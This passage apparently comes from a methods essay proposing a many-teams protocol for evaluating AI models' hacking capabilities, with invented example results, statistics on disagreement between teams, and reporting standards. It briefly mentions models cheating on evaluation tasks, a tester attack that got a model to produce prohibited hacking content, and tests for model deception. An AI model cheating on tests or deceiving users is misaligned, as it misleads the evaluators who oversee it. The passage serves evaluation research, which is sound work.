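| Attempts needed for ten teams and three models, at 500 per model | 1,500 | 15,000 | depends on how teams search |

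Two proposed combinations would add a lot for little money. Organisers could slip a few logs with known answers into the shared set, such as runs in which they had told a model to cheat. The study would then also measure how often each team misses cheating. Teams that build their own pipelines could also score one shared set of logs, which would separate the effect of scoring from that of elicitation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the teams' own pipelines and 2.0 points on the shared logs. If the two sources are independent, elicitation accounts for a standard deviation of √(3.9² − 2.0²) ≈ 3.3 points.

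### A protocol for ten teams

This proposed protocol uses invented figures, and any step without a named source is a new suggestion. Ten teams build their own pipelines and test three models on the hacking tasks from the invented evaluation. The framework comes from the 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues, in which 50 experts agreed on ten practices for recruiting analysts, giving them data, keeping them independent, and processing and reporting their results.

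The organisers first write the question: "In what share of attempts does the model break into the network and obtain the secret string, with its safeguards off and a limit of 5 million tokens per attempt?" They add that a string from a leftover file doesn't count, and that they will repeat any attempt in which the network crashes before the model can act. They also announce that a score of 45% or more would call for extra safeguards. These details settle the arguments over leftover files, crashed runs and pass@5. Teams still choose the prompt, scaffold, tools, scoring method and statistics, and the study compares those choices. Aczel and colleagues note that a looser question would reveal more about how analysts interpret it, but would make their results harder to compare.

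Before recruiting, the organisers set the number of teams and the entry requirements. They also tell candidates what would lead them to exclude an analysis and whether a team may revise its work, as the guidance recommends. Every team gets three weeks and the same computing budget, because otherwise the spread in results would partly reflect which teams had more money.

The organisers run a server that passes the teams' requests to the models and identifies the models only as A, B and C. This stops a team from trying harder with a model from a company it distrusts, or marking it more strictly. The names should also be hidden from the LLM judges. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and mark them more favourably. Hiding the names also prevents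 teams from using their knowledge of a particular model to prompt it better. The organisers can partly make up for this with a data sheet for each model that describes its memory limits, the format it uses to call tools and the settings that preserve its reasoning. Teams may still recognise a model, so at the end each team guesses which model was which, and the blinding has failed if most teams guess correctly.

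Each team files its plan midway through the project, because elicitation is trial and error and a plan filed on the first day would soon be out of date. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The teams therefore spend two weeks on 40 practice tasks, and then each team files its prompt, scaffold, scoring method, rules for doubtful runs and statistical model. The organisers run each frozen pipeline five times on each of 100 new tasks and send every team its own logs to score.

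Aczel and colleagues recommend asking for plans from all the teams or from none, and warn that plans can defeat the purpose of a study meant to observe how analysts' choices develop as they work. Filing plans after the practice tasks leaves the teams free to experiment with elicitation but fixes their scoring before they see the final logs.

Each team then submits a sealed first answer containing a score for each model, the standard error, a conclusion about the 45% threshold, an explanation of how the team reached it, and the team's code. Teams may not discuss the work with each other until all ten answers are in. If one team asks the organisers for clarification, every team gets the reply.

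### What the teams think of their own evidence

Two teams can report the same score while one trusts it and the other thinks the test was badly flawed. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for recording such views, developed with 37 experts. Eight questions cover how strongly the team's analysis supports the hypothesis, and ten cover concerns with the study, such as too few observations or measures that miss what they are supposed to capture. Teams fill it in after submitting their conclusions but before seeing anyone else's. They also answer one of the questions, on how plausible the hypothesis is, before they see any data, so organisers can check whether prior beliefs predict results.

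Sarafoglou and colleagues tried a near-final version of the questionnaire on a project in which 120 teams had tested whether religious people report higher well-being. All but three teams had found a clearly positive relationship. Forty-two teams answered it, about a year after the project ended. The share who found the hypothesis plausible rose from 74% before the analysis to 95% after it, and teams that had believed it beforehand did not report larger effects. The teams were most sceptical about whether the project's questions properly measured well-being and religiosity, a concern that effect sizes alone could not show. The trial was a weak test of whether the questionnaire can explain disagreement, because the teams hardly disagreed and had to recall what they had thought a year earlier.

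For an AI evaluation, the question about the hypothesis would become "Do you think this model can succeed in at least 45% of attempts?" Organisers should also ask about elicitation, for example "How much higher could a better-resourced team have scored?" If all ten teams report about 40% but eight expect that another month's work would have added ten points, their agreement is poor evidence that the model is below 45%. Organisers should treat these guesses with caution, because the brain-imaging teams badly misjudged how much their colleagues would agree with them.

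### Peer rating and joint review

While the answers are still sealed, three other teams rate each team's method on whether it can answer the question and note anything that looks like a mistake. They see the plan and the code. As in the football study, they don't see the score. Aczel and colleagues suggest also hiding the teams' names, because analysts may lose confidence in their own sound work after seeing that a more senior colleague took a different approach.

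The organisers then open the answers and rerun each team's code to check that it produces the reported score. The teams exchange logs and look for the causes of the largest gaps between their scores by changing one component at a time, for example by applying Team 4's scoring program to Team 6's logs. A panel of three outsiders classifies each cause. A cause is an error if the pipeline didn't do what the team's plan said, or if the method can't answer the question as written. Anything else is a defensible choice, even if the panel dislikes it. Where possible, the panel decides before it learns whether a correction would raise or lower the score.

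Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used a similar procedure on a smaller scale. They checked safety reports by three AI developers against the STREAM standard. For most evaluations, two of the researchers made separate judgments and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the differences and voted on the few they could not settle. They sent each developer their assessment and considered the developer's objections before finalising it.

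A review can also shrink the spread artificially, as feedback may have done in the finance project. The protocol therefore lets a team correct an error but not replace one defensible choice with another. People also look hardest for mistakes in results that stand out, so they would correct the extreme scores and miss equally serious errors in scores near the average. To prevent this, the panel should examine some randomly chosen results as thoroughly as the outliers. The organisers publish all first answers, including any that teams withdrew, alongside the corrected ones.

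### How many teams

The 2021 guidance says that one or a few additional analysts can be enough to check whether a conclusion is robust. Estimating the spread takes more teams, but the expert panel did not settle on a number.

If the teams' results follow a bell curve, the relative precision of the estimated spread depends only on the number of teams, *n*. The quantity (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *s* is the standard deviation of the teams' results and σ is the true standard deviation among all teams of this kind. With ten teams, this quantity lies between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of studies, so in those studies the true standard deviation is between √(9/19.02) = 0.69 and √(9/2.70) = 1.83 times the estimate.

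| Number of teams | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the estimate | If no team finds the threshold crossed, share of all such teams that still might |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | up to 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | up to 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | up to 14% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | up to 6% |

The last column covers unanimous results. If 26% of all such teams would find the threshold crossed, ten teams picked at random would all find it not crossed about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10). So even if all ten teams agree that the threshold was not crossed, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one in four of all such teams finding that it was.

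Five teams are too few for most purposes, because with an estimated spread of 4 points, the true spread could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5. Ten teams give a usable estimate, and twenty are clearly better if organisers can find them. Both columns of the table assume that the teams are a random sample of the evaluators that readers care about. Ten teams that trained together and use the same default scaffold provide less information than the table indicates. AI agents can provide cheap extra analyses, but runs of the same model tend to make similar choices, so organisers should report them separately and not count them as teams.

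With a fixed budget for running the models, adding teams is better than adding repetitions. The 15,000 attempts in the protocol would also be enough for 25 teams to run each task twice, which would narrow the interval for the spread to between 0.78 and 1.39 times the estimate. Each score would be noisier, but organisers could estimate the noise from the two repetitions and subtract it, which they could not do with a single run.

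### Reporting the results

The table gives an invented set of results, in percent, after the joint review.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44 | 47 | 41 | 52 | 46 | 39 | 42 | 49 | 43 | 47 |
| Model B | 38 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 36 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 44 | 37 |
| Model C | 30 | 29 | 27 | 35 | 31 | 24 | 30 | 33 | 28 | 33 |

Team 7 had first reported 22%, 31% and 18%. The review found that the team's parser missed the secret string whenever a model printed it in capitals, which Model A often did. The other teams' scores did not change.

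| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after review | 45.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Standard deviation, first answers | 8.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation, after review | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Teams with a score of 45% or more | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | none |
| Teams that call for extra safeguards | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | none |

Readers need both standard deviations because the larger one shows how far off a single team's published score might be if nobody checked it, and the smaller one shows how much sound analyses still disagree. Organisers should also report the interquartile range, which only fell from 5.5 to 4.8 points for Model A when correcting one parser halved the standard deviation. The intervals for the spread assume that the teams' results follow a bell curve, and an outlier like Team 7's first answer violates that assumption. After the review, the interval for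 Model A runs from 2.7 to 7.2 points.

Suppose the teams report an average standard error of 4.5 points for Model A. The spread between teams is then 0.9 times that standard error. A single team's 95% interval would extend 8.8 points either way if it covered only sampling error, and 11.7 points if it also covered the variation between teams.

Eight teams rank Model A first and two rank B first, while all ten rank C last. Two teams picked at random would disagree about the top place 36% of the time. Models account for 79% of the variation in scores, teams for 13%, and the interaction between them plus noise for 8%. The five repetitions can be used to estimate how much of that 8% is noise. If scores from single passes through the 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the average of five passes has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and noise makes up about a third of the 8%.

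Half of the ten teams put Model A at or above the threshold, but with so few teams, the 95% interval for that share runs from 19% to 81%. Seven teams call for extra safeguards, including two of those with scores just below 45%, which thought their margin of error was too wide to rule the capability out. Organisers should publish these votes alongside the scores, because readers can't tell from the scores alone how the teams interpreted them.

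### The average or the best result

Whether to report the teams' average or their best result depends on the question. The International Network recommends the average for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. If a company wants to know how often an office assistant leaks confidential data, the average is appropriate, because its customers will use many different set-ups and one unusually good or bad set-up is not representative. But evaluators' pipelines may not resemble customers' set-ups, and an average over ten elaborate research scaffolds could be a poor guide to ordinary offices. Organisers should therefore ask the teams to imitate ordinary use.

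For a dangerous capability, the best valid result matters more, because an attacker needs only one set-up that works. If one team shows that a model can break into a network, the model has that capability even if nine other teams failed to elicit it. Averaging the ten results would count the nine teams' weaker elicitation as evidence about the model. OpenAI's playbook similarly calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" for claims about capability. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, where one successful attack matters even if other testers find none. According to the playbook, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

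The best result is a flawed measure because it rises with the number of teams. An additional team can raise the maximum but never lower it. The table shows the expected maximum if the teams' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Number of teams | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 45.0% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

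A model tested by 20 teams will therefore tend to look more capable than an identical model tested by five. Developers could also keep the best score low by inviting fewer teams. The best score means little unless it is reported with the number of teams, their time and their budgets.

The highest score also often comes from a lucky run or an undetected error. A team that counts cheating as success may well come first, so the best result must pass the joint review. The organisers should then rerun the winning pipeline on new tasks and report the new score. In the example, Team 8's score of 45% for Model B just reaches the threshold. But if each score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the variance in Model B's scores is noise. On average, Team 8's 5-point lead over the average would then shrink by about a quarter in a rerun, giving a score of about 44%.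 Team 4's 52% for Model A would fall only to about 51%, so the conclusion that Model A can reach the threshold is much safer.

A best result should also come from a team with resources similar to those of the people it is meant to represent. OpenAI's playbook warns that a test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. It recommends reporting the expected cost per success when attempts can be repeated. For example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $20 each costs an attacker about $400 per success, which could be alarming even though 5% looks low.

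The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned tendencies, such as whether a model would deceive its users. For these tendencies, neither the average nor the worst case is obviously the right summary. The average shows how often the behaviour occurs in the situations the teams thought of, while the worst case may come from a situation so contrived that it would never arise. For now, the best option seems to be to publish the whole distribution and describe the situations that produced the extreme results.

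### One standard protocol instead

The main alternative to independent analysis is to make everyone use the same method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that the lack of technical standards leads outside assessors to design and analyse their tests inconsistently, which makes the results hard to compare. NIST (2026) reports that a preliminary consensus on practices for automated evaluation emerged when members of the International Network met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025.

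A standard protocol works well for tracking change. OpenAI's playbook gives METR's time horizons as an example, because METR uses shared tasks, scoring, curve fitting and a few reusable scaffolds for all the models it reports together. When METR moved to new software and enlarged its set of tasks, it retested models with the new set-up. Readers can therefore be more confident that a higher score means a better model. If a study used ten independent pipelines one year and ten different ones the next, differences between the teams would account for part of any change in scores.

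But when every team follows the same protocol, they all repeat its mistakes. Reed and colleagues give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If every laboratory had adopted the easier version, they would all have reported no progress, and their agreement would have made the finding look reliable.

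Adding more teams doesn't correct a bias in the protocol they share. If ten teams all use a protocol that understates the model's score by 6 points, their average is still 6 points too low, however closely they agree. Their agreement shows only that different people can carry out the protocol consistently, as in ISO's laboratory trials. The Frontier Model Forum says that confidence in a safety claim grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

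Standardisation may not remove the spread in results, since many of the economists in the DACA experiment did not follow the prescribed design exactly. A sensible compromise is for every team to run a standard protocol once and then its own pipeline. If two teams get different scores from the standard protocol, the cause is noise or a mistake in carrying it out. The difference between a team's two scores shows the effect of its own choices. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators for something close to this proposal. It wants tests of its models' capabilities to include at least a common baseline run in Codex, its coding agent.

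For routine tests of models far from any threshold, the standard run alone is probably enough. Independent pipelines are worth the money when a standard score is close to a threshold or when the decision would be hard to reverse.

### Cost, access and the developer's influence

At an assumed $10 an attempt, the protocol's 15,000 attempts would cost $150,000. Ten teams of two people working for three weeks would add 60 person-weeks, or $240,000 at $4,000 a week, and the organisers and the review panel would cost extra. Giving the teams shared logs would cut the cost of the runs to $15,000. Expertise may be harder to find than money. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a dangerous field. A many-team study should concentrate on results that are surprising,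 critical to safety or close to a threshold, as the Forum says assessors usually do when they repeat a developer's tests.

Security limits the number of teams further, because the models may have their safeguards off and the logs may contain working attacks. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they get access, and then to receive only what they need. Organisers can reduce the risk by running the teams' frozen pipelines on their own machines, so that no team ever holds the model. For the most sensitive logs, teams could write their analysis code on simulated logs and the organisers could run it on the real ones, a method that Aczel and colleagues describe for personal data. But a team that can't read the real logs will miss problems that can only be found by reading them, such as an unexpected form of cheating.

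Developers control access to closed models, so they can influence the result without changing any scores. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves the company under test largely free to decide when and how deeply it is assessed. In a many-team study, an independent organiser should choose the teams, the question and the date. Before anyone knows the results, the organiser should also get the developer's agreement to publish them. During the joint review, the developer may point out factual mistakes but has no vote.

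The developer's influence is hard to exclude because its advice is valuable. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and provides records of the models' reasoning when evaluators need them to assess deception or awareness of being tested. Guidance could raise every team's score and give a better estimate of what the model can do, but it could also steer the teams towards the same approach and hide how much they would have differed. Organisers could measure its effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the teams. With five teams in each half and a standard deviation of 4 points between teams, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so only an effect of about 7 points or more would be likely to show up clearly. Giving every team the guidance after its first answers, then asking for a second round of runs,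 would be more sensitive but would cost twice as much.

### What to publish

Developers' reports rarely contain enough detail for another team to repeat a test. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues lists 28 items to disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. These include the exact version of the model, the elicitation methods, the average or maximum score, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Under the standard, developers should also state which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether they set these criteria before or after the test, and any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues say most of these points also apply to other risks, such as hacking.

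Reed and colleagues compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports were published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. There were seven criteria that no report met even partially, including full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn the report's conclusions.

STREAM lets a developer leave out details that could help an attacker, provided the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. A many-team study could handle its prompts and transcripts in the same way and still publish the scores, since nobody could learn how to break into a network from the scores alone.

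STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a badly flawed evaluation can satisfy every criterion. None of the 28 criteria covers whether a second team got the same result. A many-team study would also need to report the number of teams and how the organisers chose them, every first answer, every correction with its reason, and each team's conclusion about the threshold. OpenAI's playbook calls for reports to show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. Readers could compare ten teams' scores to see how much the result depends on who made the judgment.
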